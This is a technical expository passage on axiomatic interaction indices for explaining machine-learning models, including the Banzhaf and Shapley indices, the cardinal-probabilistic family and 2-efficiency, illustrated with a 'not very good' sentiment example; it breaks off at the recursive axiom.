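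For a single feature, the weights $p_T^i$ must also sum to 1, because the feature $i$ adds 1 in every context in the game $u_i$, and the first part of the axiom therefore requires a value of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues leave this condition out of their statement of the theorem, but it is necessary. For example, doubling every Banzhaf score gives another weighted sum of derivatives, but "thanks" would then have a value of 2 even though it always adds 1. For groups of two or more features, the weights can have any sum. Linearity and the dummy axiom allow the two weights for "not" and "good" to be 10 and −3, for example.

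The two axioms also completely determine the index of a model that only adds its inputs. Every feature in such a model is a dummy, so each one has a value of $v(i)$ and every larger group has an index of zero.

### When is an ignored feature a dummy?

One would expect a feature that the model doesn't use to have a value of zero and no interactions. The dummy axiom is a condition on the game rather than the model, so whether it guarantees this depends on how features are masked.

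The guarantee holds with baseline masking, because replacing a feature that the model ignores cannot change the output, so the feature adds zero to every coalition. The same is true of marginal masking. Under both methods, a feature is also a dummy if it enters the model only through its own additive term. The constant $v(i)$ is then the term's actual value minus its baseline or average value, respectively.

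Conditional masking can break the guarantee when features are correlated. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* uses the example of the model $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the input to explain is (0, 1). Keeping nothing gives an expected output of 0, and keeping $x_1$ gives 0 with or without $x_2$. But keeping only $x_2 = 1$ gives 0.5, because a high $x_2$ makes a high $x_1$ more likely. $x_2$ therefore isn't a dummy, since it adds 0.5 to the empty set and 0 to $x_1$. Its Banzhaf value is 0.25 (with two features, the Shapley value is the same). The pair has an interaction of $0 - 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, even though the model uses only $x_1$.

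Something similar happens with real data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) examines a linear model that predicts diabetes from 10 variables but ignores 7 of them. Baseline masking gives these 7 a value of zero, as it should, while conditional masking can give large values to ignored variables that are correlated with the others. The paper attributes the problem to the Shapley value's origins in cooperative game theory, which has no counterpart to the distribution of the features. It also discusses fairness audits, where a lender's model might ignore a feature that a rule forbids it to use. Conditional masking could still give that feature a large score, making it look as though the model had broken the rule.

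Some researchers think a nonzero score can be appropriate in such cases. If a model relies on postcode, and postcode is correlated with ethnicity, a nonzero score for ethnicity may reveal an indirect influence that an auditor wants to know about. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* doesn't take a side. It proposes "functional" versions of the axioms, which are conditions on the model itself, so that users can check whether a combination of masking and index gives the guarantee they want. But conditional masking is a poor choice for an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses a feature at all.

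Conversely, a feature can be a dummy in the game even though the model uses it. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both features. At the input (0, 2), the first feature already equals its baseline, so masking it changes nothing, and it has a value of zero and no interaction with the second. At (1, 2), the first feature adds 1 when the second is absent and 0 when the second is present, so the pair has an interaction of −1. In general, baseline masking gives zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline. If the baseline for age is the average age, the explanation for an applicant of exactly average age will show no effect of age, however much the model relies on it.

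### Symmetry

The symmetry axiom requires that relabelling the features make no difference. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, which assigns each feature the label of some feature, possibly its own, without using any label twice. The relabelled game $\pi v$ gives $\pi(S)$ the score that $S$ had in $v$. The axiom is

$$I(\pi v, \pi(S)) = I(v, S)$$

for every permutation, game and nonempty coalition. If we had numbered the words 1 = good, 2 = not and 3 = very, then "not" and "good" should still have an index of −8.5.

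Together with linearity and the dummy axiom, symmetry makes the weight $p_T^S$ depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$ and the total number of features $n$. The proof uses a game $\hat u_T$ in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains $T$ and at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. If $S$ and $T$ share no features, the derivative $\Delta_S \hat u_T$ is $(-1)^{s+1}$ in the context $T$ and zero in every other context. The index of $S$ is therefore $(-1)^{s+1} p_T^S$. Now take another group $S'$ and context $T'$ of the same sizes, also with no features in common. Some permutation turns $S$ into $S'$ and $T$ into $T'$, and therefore $\hat u_T$ into $\hat u_{T'}$. By symmetry the two indices are equal, and since $S$ and $S'$ have the same size, so are the two weights.

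In the three-word phrase, for example, swapping the labels of "very" and "good" turns the pair "not" and "good" in the context "very" into the pair "not" and "very" in the context "good". These two cases must have the same weight. The formula for any pair $ij$, with $k$ as the third word, becomes

$$I(v,ij) = p_0\, \Delta_{ij}v(\emptyset) + p_1\, \Delta_{ij}v(k),$$

with the same $p_0$ and $p_1$ for all three pairs. The following table counts how many weights remain free for three features as the axioms accumulate.

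| Axioms | Single features | Pairs | Triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 21 | 21 | 7 | 49 |
| Linearity, dummy | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Linearity, dummy, symmetry | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Under the dummy axiom, the four weights for each single feature sum to 1, which leaves three free. Symmetry makes the weights the same for all single features and gives the two one-word contexts equal weight, which leaves two free. The Banzhaf interaction index is one of infinitely many choices of these five numbers.

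Symmetry requires the index to distinguish features only by their effect on the scores $v(S)$. The model itself can still treat features differently. Word order, for instance, matters a great deal to a language model and affects the scores, but the index can't use the order again when it combines them. In a long text, it might be sensible to average a pair's joint effect only over contexts made up of nearby words. Such a rule can satisfy linearity and the dummy axiom, but it fails symmetry because its weights depend on where the words are. *Asymmetric Shapley values* deliberately drops symmetry to bring causal knowledge about the features into the values. Symmetry is therefore the natural default when we know nothing about the features except the scores, but it is less compelling when we do know something relevant.

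Masking can also lead to unequal index values for inputs that play the same role in the model. The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ is symmetric in its inputs, and at the point (1, 1) both inputs equal 1. But if the baseline is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, the index assigns them 1 and 0.5. The index still satisfies symmetry, because the axiom applies to the game, which the unequal baselines have made asymmetric.

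### No axiom follows from the other two

For each axiom there is a rule that satisfies the other two but not that one.

Let $I(v,S) = v(S)$, so that the index of a group is its worth. This index satisfies linearity and symmetry, and it gives a single dummy the correct value. But it fails the second part of the dummy axiom, because in the game $u_3$, where only "good" has any effect, the pair "very" and "good" would have an index of 1. The worth $v(S)$ is still a reasonable measure of the *total* effect of a group. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* makes the same point about the group Shapley value, which treats a group as a single player and can be nonzero when one of its members does nothing. The dummy axiom excludes measures of total effect, which is a different quantity from interaction.

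An index that keeps the Banzhaf values of single features but cubes the Banzhaf scores of all larger groups breaks only linearity. The dummy axiom holds because zero cubed is zero, and symmetry holds too. "Not" and "good" now have an index of $(-8.5)^3$, or about −614. If we double all of the model's scores, the index becomes $(-17)^3 = -4913$, which is eight times as large instead of twice. But cubing doesn't change the sign of any score or the order of the groups. Someone who only wants to rank pairs by their interaction could use the cubed scores just as well, so the case for linearity depends on wanting scores that one can add, average and compare in size.

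Breaking only symmetry requires weights that are tied to particular features. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) studies an index of this kind, in which each player $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of being present. The index of $S$ is the expected joint effect of $S$ when the other players appear independently with these probabilities. It is an average of discrete derivatives, so linearity and the dummy axiom hold. Suppose "good" is present with probability 0.9 and the other words with probability 0.5. All three words have the same role in the game $u_{123}$, which has value 1 if the full phrase is present and 0 otherwise. But the pair "not" and "very" has an index of 0.9, while "not" and "good" has an index of 0.5. A single probability for all features, as in the weighted version that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* defines, doesn't break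 symmetry. Unequal probabilities make sense if, for example, the features are sensor readings and one sensor often fails.

### Other wordings of the axioms

Authors use the names "symmetry" and "dummy" for slightly different conditions, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing theorems from different papers.

Tsai and colleagues state symmetry as equal treatment. Two features $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable in a game if $v(T \cup i) = v(T \cup j)$ for every $T$ that contains neither of them. The axiom then requires $I(v, T \cup i) = I(v, T \cup j)$ for every such $T$. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) uses the same wording for the values of single players. Equal values alone don't make two features interchangeable. For example, "very" and "good" both have a Banzhaf value of 0.75, but "very" scores 0 on its own and "good" scores 4. *Unifying Attribution-Based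 Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* uses "symmetry" only for equal treatment and calls the permutation version "anonymity". *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using power indices to explain AI models, lists symmetry and "weak anonymity" as separate properties of the Banzhaf index.

The permutation version of the symmetry axiom implies equal treatment, because swapping two interchangeable features doesn't change the game. The reverse doesn't hold in general. For example, if we multiplied all the Banzhaf scores in a game by the score of the feature labelled 1, interchangeable features would still have equal scores, but giving the label 1 to a different feature could change every score.

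That rule isn't linear, and the two versions of symmetry are equivalent under linearity and the dummy axiom. "Very" and "good" are interchangeable in the game $u_{12} + u_{13}$, so equal treatment requires the pairs 12 and 13 to have the same index there. The pair 12 has index zero in $u_{13}$, because "very" has no effect in that game, and the pair 13 likewise has index zero in $u_{12}$. By linearity, the index of 12 in $u_{12}$ must then equal the index of 13 in $u_{13}$. Repeating such swaps, along with swaps of two members of the same unanimity game, shows that the index of $S$ in $u_T$ can depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Since every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, the permutation version follows.

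The difference between the two versions of the dummy axiom matters more. Tsai and colleagues apply theirs only to null features, which add zero to every coalition, and require the index to be zero for every coalition that contains one. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* also uses "dummy player" in this narrower sense. A null feature is a dummy with $v(i) = 0$, so the null-feature version is weaker. It is also less sensitive to the output scale. A feature that never changes the output is null in both log-odds and probabilities, but one that always adds 2 to the log-odds usually isn't a dummy in probabilities.

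The derivation for "not" and "good" only used null features, so linearity and the weaker null version of the dummy axiom are enough to give a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. Any group of two or more features that contains a dummy then has an index of zero. The null version doesn't fix the scale for single features, however. Doubling every Banzhaf score satisfies the null version but violates the dummy version, because it gives "thanks" a value of 2. The scale is fixed if the index also satisfies interaction efficiency, which requires the scores of all the groups to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In $u_i$ every group that contains another feature has an index of zero, so the index of $i$ must be 1. The Banzhaf index doesn't satisfy interaction efficiency. It satisfies 2-efficiency instead, but so does the index with all its scores doubled. A characterisation of the Banzhaf index that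 combines 2-efficiency with the null version therefore needs another condition to fix the scale.

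## Which indices satisfy all three axioms?

Linearity, dummy and symmetry don't single out the Banzhaf interaction index. If we multiply every pair's Banzhaf score by 7 and leave single features and larger groups unchanged, the resulting index also satisfies all three axioms. In "not very good", the pair "not" and "good" then has a score of −59.5, "very" and "good" 10.5, and "not" and "very" −3.5. The new index is linear because multiplying by a fixed number preserves weighted sums. It satisfies the dummy axiom because seven times zero is still zero and the values of single features haven't changed. It satisfies symmetry because the factor of 7 depends only on the size of the group.

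An index multiplied by −7 still satisfies the three axioms, so they don't determine whether words that reinforce each other get a positive score. They also allow different weights for different contexts, such as 3 for a pair's joint effect when the third word is absent and −2 when it is present. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) calls every index that satisfies the three axioms a cardinal interaction index.

Fujimoto and colleagues narrow this class by adding the dummy partnership axiom, which makes the weights sum to 1, and k-monotonicity, which makes them nonnegative.

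### The dummy partnership axiom

A partnership is a coalition whose members have no effect unless all of them are present. Formally, $P$ is a partnership if $v(T \cup S) = v(T)$ for every proper subset $S$ of $P$ and every coalition $T$ that contains no member of $P$. A sentiment model might treat "top notch" this way, with neither word affecting the score without the other. If the complete partnership also adds exactly $v(P)$ to the value of every such $T$, it is a dummy partnership. Every coalition $P$ is a dummy partnership in its own unanimity game $u_P$, and a dummy feature is a dummy partnership with one member.

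The axiom treats a dummy partnership like a single dummy feature:

- its index is its worth, $I(v,P) = v(P)$, and
- every larger group that contains it has index zero, $I(v, S \cup P) = 0$ for every nonempty $S$ outside $P$.

If "top notch" adds 3 to every score, the pair must have an index of 3. The rule with the factor of 7 gives the pair an index of 21, so it violates the axiom.

The joint effect of a dummy partnership $P$ is $v(P)$ in every context, so a summary of its joint effects should also be $v(P)$, as the first part requires. The second part follows from linearity and the dummy axiom, because the joint effect of $P$ never changes, so every larger group that contains $P$ has a derivative of zero.

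The axiom thus serves to fix the scale for groups of two or more features, as the dummy axiom does for single features. Someone who only ranks pairs against other pairs doesn't need it, since multiplying every pair's score by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. But it matters for comparing groups of different sizes. A score of −59.5 for "not" and "good" would be much larger in magnitude than the −4.25 for "not" alone, mostly because of the factor of 7.

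### k-monotonicity

The weights 3 and −2 sum to 1, so the dummy partnership axiom allows them. Excluding them requires a condition on signs.

A game is monotone if adding a feature never lowers the score, which means that $\Delta_i v(T) \ge 0$ for every feature and context. For $k \ge 2$, a game is $k$-monotone if

$$\Delta_S v(T) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } S \text{ with } 2 \le s \le k \text{ and all } T \subseteq N \setminus S.$$

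In other words, no group of between 2 and $k$ features has a negative joint effect in any context. Fujimoto and colleagues start from an equivalent inequality about unions and intersections of $k$ coalitions, which for $k = 2$ is $v(A \cup B) \ge v(A) + v(B) - v(A \cap B)$. The game for the phrase "very good" alone is monotone and 2-monotone, because its scores are 0, 0, 4 and 6 and the joint effect is 2. With "not" added, the game has neither property.

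The monotonicity axiom requires each individual feature to have a nonnegative value in a monotone game. The $k$-monotonicity axiom requires, for every $k \ge 2$, that every group of 2 to $k$ features have a nonnegative index in a $k$-monotone game. A negative index indicates that features interfere with each other, so a group whose members reinforce each other whichever other features are present shouldn't have one.

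The weights 3 and −2 fail this test in the game $u_{13} + u_{123}$. In this game, the joint effect of "not" and "good" is 1 without "very" and 2 with it, and no other pair has a negative joint effect in any context. Yet the weights give "not" and "good" an index of $3 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -1$.

As with the dummy axiom, linearity extends the restriction on the weights to every game, even though few real models produce games without negative joint effects.

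### What the two conditions leave

Theorem 4.1 of Fujimoto and colleagues leaves symmetry aside. It states that an index satisfies additivity, monotonicity, k-monotonicity and the dummy partnership axiom if and only if it has the form

$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T^S\, \Delta_S v(T), \qquad p_T^S \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T^S = 1.$$

This is called a probabilistic interaction index because we can interpret the weights as the probabilities of the contexts and the index as the expected joint effect.

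Additivity requires that the index of $v + w$ be the sum of the indices of $v$ and $w$. This is weaker than linearity, so the proof first has to derive linearity. Additivity alone implies that multiplying a game by a rational number multiplies its index by the same number. To extend this to any real $\lambda$, let $u_T$ be a unanimity game and let $a$ and $b$ be rational numbers with $a \le \lambda \le b$. The games $(\lambda - a)u_T$ and $(b - \lambda)u_T$ are monotone and $k$-monotone for every $k$, so all their indices are nonnegative. The index of $\lambda u_T$ therefore lies between $a$ and $b$ times the index of $u_T$, and letting $a$ and $b$ approach $\lambda$ shows that it equals $\lambda$ times the index of $u_T$.

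The dummy partnership axiom includes the dummy axiom, so the index is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. In the game $u_S$, the discrete derivative with respect to $S$ is 1 in every context, so the index of $S$ equals the sum of its weights. $S$ is also a dummy partnership worth 1 in this game, so the axiom requires its index to be 1, and the weights therefore sum to 1.

To show that a weight is nonnegative, we need a game that isolates it. For "not" and "good" in the context without "very", let each single word be worth 0, each pair 1 and the full phrase 2. The joint effect of any pair is then 1 without the third word and 0 with it. This game is 2-monotone, so the index of "not" and "good" can't be negative, and that index equals the weight on the context without "very". The game $u_{123}$ isolates the other weight. Fujimoto and colleagues construct such a game for every group $S$ and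 context $T$. The game for a group of $s$ features is $s$-monotone, so the proof needs the axiom for every $k$, not only for pairs.

The converse is easy, because an average with nonnegative weights can't be negative if none of the numbers in it are.

Theorem 4.2 adds symmetry, which makes the weights depend only on the sizes of the sets. The result is a cardinal-probabilistic interaction index:

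$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_t^s(n)\, \Delta_S v(T), \qquad p_t^s(n) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{n-s} \binom{n-s}{t} p_t^s(n) = 1.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the contexts of size $t$. (*SHAP-IQ* uses the same name but asks only that the weights sum to 1, which would let 3 and −2 back in.)

For three features, the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms leave five free weights. The dummy partnership axiom reduces these to three, with two for single features, one for pairs and none for the triple. Every index in the family gives the full phrase a score of −1. The score for "not" and "good" is a weighted average of −8 and −9, so the choice of index can change it by at most one point.

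### A random probability of being present

Theorem 4.3 describes the whole family in another way. Every cardinal-probabilistic index averages the results of this procedure:

1. Draw a number $x$ between 0 and 1 from a distribution $F_s$.
2. Include each feature outside $S$ with probability $x$, independently of the others.
3. Take the joint effect of $S$ in the resulting context.

For a given $x$, a particular context of $t$ features has probability $x^t(1-x)^{n-s-t}$. Averaging over $x$ gives its weight,

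$$p_t^s(n) = \int_0^1 (1-x)^{n-s-t}\, x^t\, dF_s(x).$$

Here $F_s(x)$ is the probability of drawing a number no larger than $x$. The distribution can differ between pairs and triples, but it can't depend on the total number of features $n$.

The proof uses null features. Fujimoto and colleagues define an index for games of every finite size at once, and they regard a game as unchanged if it gains a feature that does nothing. The scores must then stay the same as well. Each old context $T$ splits into two new ones, with and without the null feature, and the joint effect of $S$ is the same in both. The two new weights must therefore add up to the old one:

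$$p_t^s(n) = p_t^s(n+1) + p_{t+1}^s(n+1).$$

This relates the weights for all values of $n$. Applying it repeatedly expresses every weight in terms of the numbers $\alpha_m = p_m^s(s+m)$, the weights on the complete context when there are $m$ features outside $S$. Because no weight is negative, these numbers satisfy the condition in Hausdorff's moment problem, so there is exactly one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 under which the average of $x^m$ is $\alpha_m$ for every $m$.

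The requirement that one rule cover every number of features is essential. With only four features, we could score a pair by averaging its joint effect over the two contexts that contain exactly one of the other features. These weights of 1/2 are nonnegative, sum to 1 and depend only on the context's size. No distribution of $x$ produces them, however, because each of these contexts has probability $x(1-x)$, which never exceeds 1/4. If we added a fifth feature that the model ignored, keeping the pair's score unchanged would require a negative weight. The theorem is therefore a little stronger than someone with a fixed set of features, such as the columns of one table, needs.

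### Five members of the family

The distribution also determines how much each Möbius coefficient counts. With fair coins, the $t-s$ additional features of a larger group $T$ are all present with probability $1/2^{t-s}$. For a general $x$ the probability is $x^{t-s}$, and averaging it over $x$ gives the weight on $m(T)$:

$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} q_t^s\, m(T), \qquad q_t^s = \int_0^1 x^{t-s}\, dF_s(x).$$

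Fujimoto and colleagues list the distributions and weights for five indices. The last column below gives the score of the pair {1,2} in the unanimity game on four features, $u_{1234}$.

| Index | Presence probability $x$ | Weight on $m(T)$ | Score of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | $1/2^{t-s}$ | 1/4 |
| Shapley | uniform between 0 and 1 | $1/(t-s+1)$ | 1/3 |
| Chaining | distribution function $x^s$ | $s/t$ | 1/2 |
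| Möbius | always 0 | 1 if $T = S$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Co-Möbius | always 1 | 1 | 1 |

In $u_{1234}$, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 1 if features 3 and 4 are both present and 0 otherwise, so the score is the probability that both are present, which is the average of $x^2$. For Banzhaf this is $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$, and for Shapley it is $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/3$. For a pair, $x$ has density $2x$ under the chaining index, which gives $\int_0^1 x^2 \cdot 2x\,dx = 1/2$. The Möbius index never includes the other two features and the co-Möbius index always does, so their scores are 0 and 1.

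The chaining distribution has a simple interpretation in terms of arrival times. Suppose each feature arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All $s$ members of $S$ have arrived by time $x$ with probability $x^s$, and each other feature has arrived by then with probability $x$. The chaining index is therefore the expected joint effect of $S$ when its last member arrives. Larger groups take longer to complete, so their contexts tend to include more of the other features. For a single feature, the arrival time is uniform, and the chaining index, like the Shapley interaction index, gives the Shapley value.

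The Möbius index of $S$ is the Möbius coefficient $m(S)$. Fujimoto and colleagues call it the internal interaction index and show that it is the only member of the family in which a group's score doesn't depend on features outside the group. It is also the only member whose scores for all coalitions add up to $v(N)$, because in $u_T$ the group $T$ already receives the full worth of 1, so with nonnegative weights every smaller group must receive zero.

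The co-Möbius index, or external interaction index, is the joint effect of $S$ when all other features are present, $\Delta_S v(N \setminus S)$. *Decomposition of interaction indices* writes every index in the family as the external index minus a weighted sum of the changes that the other features make to the joint effect of $S$. For "not" and "good", the external index is −9 and the presence of "very" changes the joint effect by −1. The Banzhaf index gives that change a weight of 1/2, so its value is $-9 - \tfrac12(-1) = -8.5$.

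The members differ only in their weights, so software can treat them together. *shapiq* (2024), which introduces a library for computing interaction scores, writes the Shapley, chaining and Banzhaf indices as one formula with three sets of weights. The weights a paper uses are worth checking, because *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* prints the chaining weights under the name of the Shapley interaction index. Those weights would give the pair in $u_{1234}$ a score of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

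### Which Möbius weights are possible?

An index defined by choosing the Möbius weights directly may not satisfy all three axioms. Suppose an index counts groups with one additional feature at half weight and ignores larger groups. With four features, this is the same as averaging a pair's joint effect over the contexts with exactly one other feature, so it fails for the same reason.

Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, give a general test. A list of weights with $q_s^s = 1$ belongs to a cardinal-probabilistic index exactly when

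$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} (-1)^i \binom{m}{i} q_{t+i}^s \ge 0$$

for every $m \ge 0$ and every $t \ge s$. For the proposed weights 1, 1/2, 0, 0, the sum with $m = 3$ and $t = s$ is $1 - \tfrac32 + 0 - 0 = -\tfrac12$. The weights would require $x$ to average 1/2 while $x^2$ averages zero, which is impossible.

More generally, an index in the family either ignores all larger groups, as the Möbius index does, or gives some weight to every one of them. Among the indices that give groups with one additional feature a weight of 1/2, the Banzhaf index gives the least weight to groups with more. A weight of 1/2 means that $x$ averages 1/2, and the averages of $x^2$ and higher powers are then smallest when $x$ doesn't vary. The Banzhaf weights therefore fall to 1/4 and 1/8 for two and three additional features, while the Shapley weights fall only to 1/3 and 1/4.

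Marichal and Mathonet derive another named index, beyond the five in the table, from a least-squares problem in decision aid. In their index, $x$ follows a beta distribution that peaks at 1/2 and becomes narrower for larger groups. The pair in $u_{1234}$ scores 2/7, which is between its Banzhaf and Shapley scores.

### The family and the multilinear extension

The Banzhaf interaction index is a derivative of the multilinear extension $g$ at the centre of the cube. Theorem 4.4 extends this to the whole family:

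$$I(v,S) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^s g}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_s}}(x, \dots, x)\, dF_s(x), \qquad S = \{i_1, \dots, i_s\}.$$

Every index in the family averages the same derivative along the diagonal from the empty corner of the cube to the full one, and $F_s$ sets the weight of each point. For "not" and "good", the derivative on the diagonal is $-8 - x$, so the score is −8 minus the weighted average of $x$. This gives −8.5 for Banzhaf and Shapley, −8.67 for chaining, −8 for Möbius and −9 for co-Möbius.

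Fujimoto and colleagues also expand the derivative around the centre, which converts a complete list of Banzhaf scores into any other member of the family:

$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \left[\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac12\right)^{t-s} dF_s(x)\right] I_B(v,T).$$

In $u_{1234}$, the pair {1,2} has a Banzhaf score of 1/4, the two triples that contain it have 1/2 each, and the full group has 1. For the chaining index, the brackets are 1, 1/6 and 1/12, so the pair's chaining score is $\tfrac14 + 2 \cdot \tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac12$, as in the table. This calculation needs no further model runs.

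Fixing $x$ at any other number $p$ also gives a member of the family. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* points out that every cardinal-probabilistic index is a mixture of these fixed-$p$ indices, and that the Shapley interaction index is the mixture that weights all values of $p$ equally. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) introduced the use of fixed-$p$ indices to explain models that match images to text, and *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) builds on this approach.

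The choice of $p$ can decide the sign of an interaction. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* gives the example of a three-player vote in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. Without the third player, the other two need each other to win, so their joint effect is 1. With the third player, either of them is enough, so their joint effect is −1. If the third player is present with probability $p$, the expected joint effect is $1 - 2p$. The Möbius index therefore gives the pair 1 and the co-Möbius index −1, while the chaining index gives −1/3 and the Banzhaf and Shapley indices give 0. All five satisfy every axiom in this section, so singling out the Banzhaf index requires further axioms about merging features.

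## Which further axioms single out the Banzhaf index?

The Banzhaf value differs from every other value in the family in how it behaves when two features become one. Suppose we merge "very" and "good" into a single feature, written [23], which the model receives either whole or not at all. The resulting reduced game has two features, and its scores come from the old table: 0 for "not", 6 for "very good" and −3 for both together. The 2-efficiency axiom requires the merged feature to have the combined value of the two features that it replaces,

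$$I(v,i) + I(v,j) = I(v_{[ij]}, [ij]),$$

where $v_{[ij]}$ is the reduced game.

The merged feature adds 6 without "not" and −3 with it, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 1.5. "Very" and "good" had Banzhaf values of 0.75 each, which add up to 1.5, so the axiom holds here. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 1.5, because Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal when there are only two features, but the separate Shapley values add up to 1.33. The difference comes from the three-way Möbius coefficient of −1. The Shapley value gives "very" and "good" two thirds of this coefficient in total, but gives the merged feature only half.

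The Banzhaf value satisfies the axiom because it counts the contexts with and without the other feature of a pair equally. In every context, this averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the pair can be added. For example, if "not" is present, adding "very" and then "good" changes the score by 0 and then by −3, while the reverse order changes it by −4 and then by 1. The total is −3 in both orders, so the averages, 0.5 for "very" and −3.5 for "good", also sum to −3.

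Nowak, in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (1997), credits the axiom to Ehud Lehrer, whose 1988 theorems used a weaker version in which a merger may raise the total but never lower it. The weaker version isn't always enough to single out the Banzhaf value. Nowak considers the rule that gives each feature its smallest marginal contribution, which is 0 for "very", −4 for "good" and −3 for the two merged. Under this rule a merger never lowers the total, and the rule treats dummy and interchangeable features correctly, but it is neither additive nor the Banzhaf value. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, shows that for additive rules the weaker version implies that a merger leaves the total unchanged, because applying the inequality to the game $-v$ reverses it.

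### Why 2-efficiency forces equal weights

Grabisch and Roubens prove that 2-efficiency leaves only the Banzhaf value. Linearity, dummy and symmetry already make the value of a feature a weighted sum of its marginal contributions, with a weight $p_t(n)$ for each context of size $t$. Adding the values of $i$ and $j$, and collecting the terms for each set $T$ that contains neither of them, gives

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \Big( 2p_{t+1}(n)\, v(T \cup ij) + \big(p_t(n) - p_{t+1}(n)\big)\big(v(T \cup i) + v(T \cup j)\big) - 2p_t(n)\, v(T) \Big).$$

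The value of the merged feature, in a game with one feature fewer, is

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} p_t(n-1)\,\big(v(T \cup ij) - v(T)\big).$$

The two sums have to agree for every game. No coalition in the reduced game contains one of the two features without the other, so the scores $v(T \cup i)$ and $v(T \cup j)$ must drop out of the first sum. That requires $p_t(n) = p_{t+1}(n)$, so all contexts have the same weight. Comparing the other terms gives $2p_t(n) = p_t(n-1)$, so each additional feature halves the weight. A game with a single feature has one context, whose weight is 1 by the dummy axiom. The weight with $n$ features is therefore $1/2^{n-1}$. The Shapley weights for three features, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, do not satisfy $p_t(n) = p_{t+1}(n)$.

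This proof uses more than it needs. Nowak had already replaced linearity with a condition from H. Peyton Young's work on the Shapley value, under which a feature with the same marginal contributions in two games must have the same value in both. Casajus then found that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency are enough by themselves, which makes the symmetry axiom redundant in both Lehrer's and Nowak's theorems. (He admits that he had made the same mistake in an earlier paper, where he claimed that his axioms were independent.)

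His argument is easiest to follow in the unanimity game $u_{123}$, which is worth 1 only when all three features are present. Let their values be $a$, $b$ and $c$, which may differ, and let a merged feature keep the name of one of its members. Merging feature 3 into feature 1 leaves the game $u_{12}$, in which feature 1 must have the value $a + c$. Merging feature 3 into feature 2 also leaves $u_{12}$, in which feature 2 must have the value $b + c$. If we now merge these two, the result is a single dummy feature worth 1, so

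$$a + b + 2c = 1.$$

Exchanging the roles of the features gives $a + 2b + c = 1$ and $2a + b + c = 1$, and the only solution is $a = b = c = 1/4$. Equal treatment of the three features therefore follows from the mergers and does not have to be assumed.

The theorem depends on allowing games with arbitrary scores. Casajus gives another rule that satisfies both axioms when every score is 0 or 1, as for a classifier that reports only a yes-or-no decision. This rule assigns each feature its Banzhaf value when $v(N) = 1$ and zero when $v(N) = 0$.

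### Mergers of more than two features

Patel and colleagues illustrate the appeal of 2-efficiency with tokenisers, the programs that cut a text into pieces before a model processes it. One tokeniser might keep "isn't" whole and another cut it into "is" and "n't". The values of the two pieces should then add up to the value of the whole word. This assumes that the model's output stays the same, which is true if someone only groups the pieces for the explanation but may not be if the model receives differently cut text.

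2-efficiency covers a single merger of two features. Merging all three words of "not very good" gives a feature worth −3, while the three Banzhaf values add up to −2.75. Merging in two steps shows where the sum changes. Merging "very" and "good" preserves their total of 1.5, but "not" now adds 0 in one context and −9 in the other, so its value moves from −4.25 to −4.5. The second merger then preserves the new total of −3. In general, merging two features changes the value of a third by a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index of all three. The value of three features merged at once differs from the sum of their separate values by the same amount.

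This affects the example that Patel and colleagues use. Their second tokeniser also cuts "absolutely" into "absolut" and "ely", so two words change at once. The values of "is" and "n't" add up to the value of "isn't" as long as "absolutely" stays in pieces. If we merge those pieces too, the value of "isn't" can change, and the axiom no longer guarantees the equality. Casajus notes that the Shapley value instead preserves the sum when all the players merge into one.

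2-efficiency also places no condition on groups of two or more features. We could give single features their Banzhaf values and every larger group its Möbius coefficient, and the result would satisfy 2-efficiency along with all the axioms of the cardinal-probabilistic family. "Not" and "good" would then have an index of −8 instead of −8.5. We need an axiom that connects group scores to single-feature values, or one that applies to groups directly.

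### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens first connect the two. Their recursive axiom requires that for every group $S$ of at least two features and every member $j$,

$$I(v,S) = I(v_{\cup j}, S \setminus j) - I(v_{-j}, S \setminus j).$$

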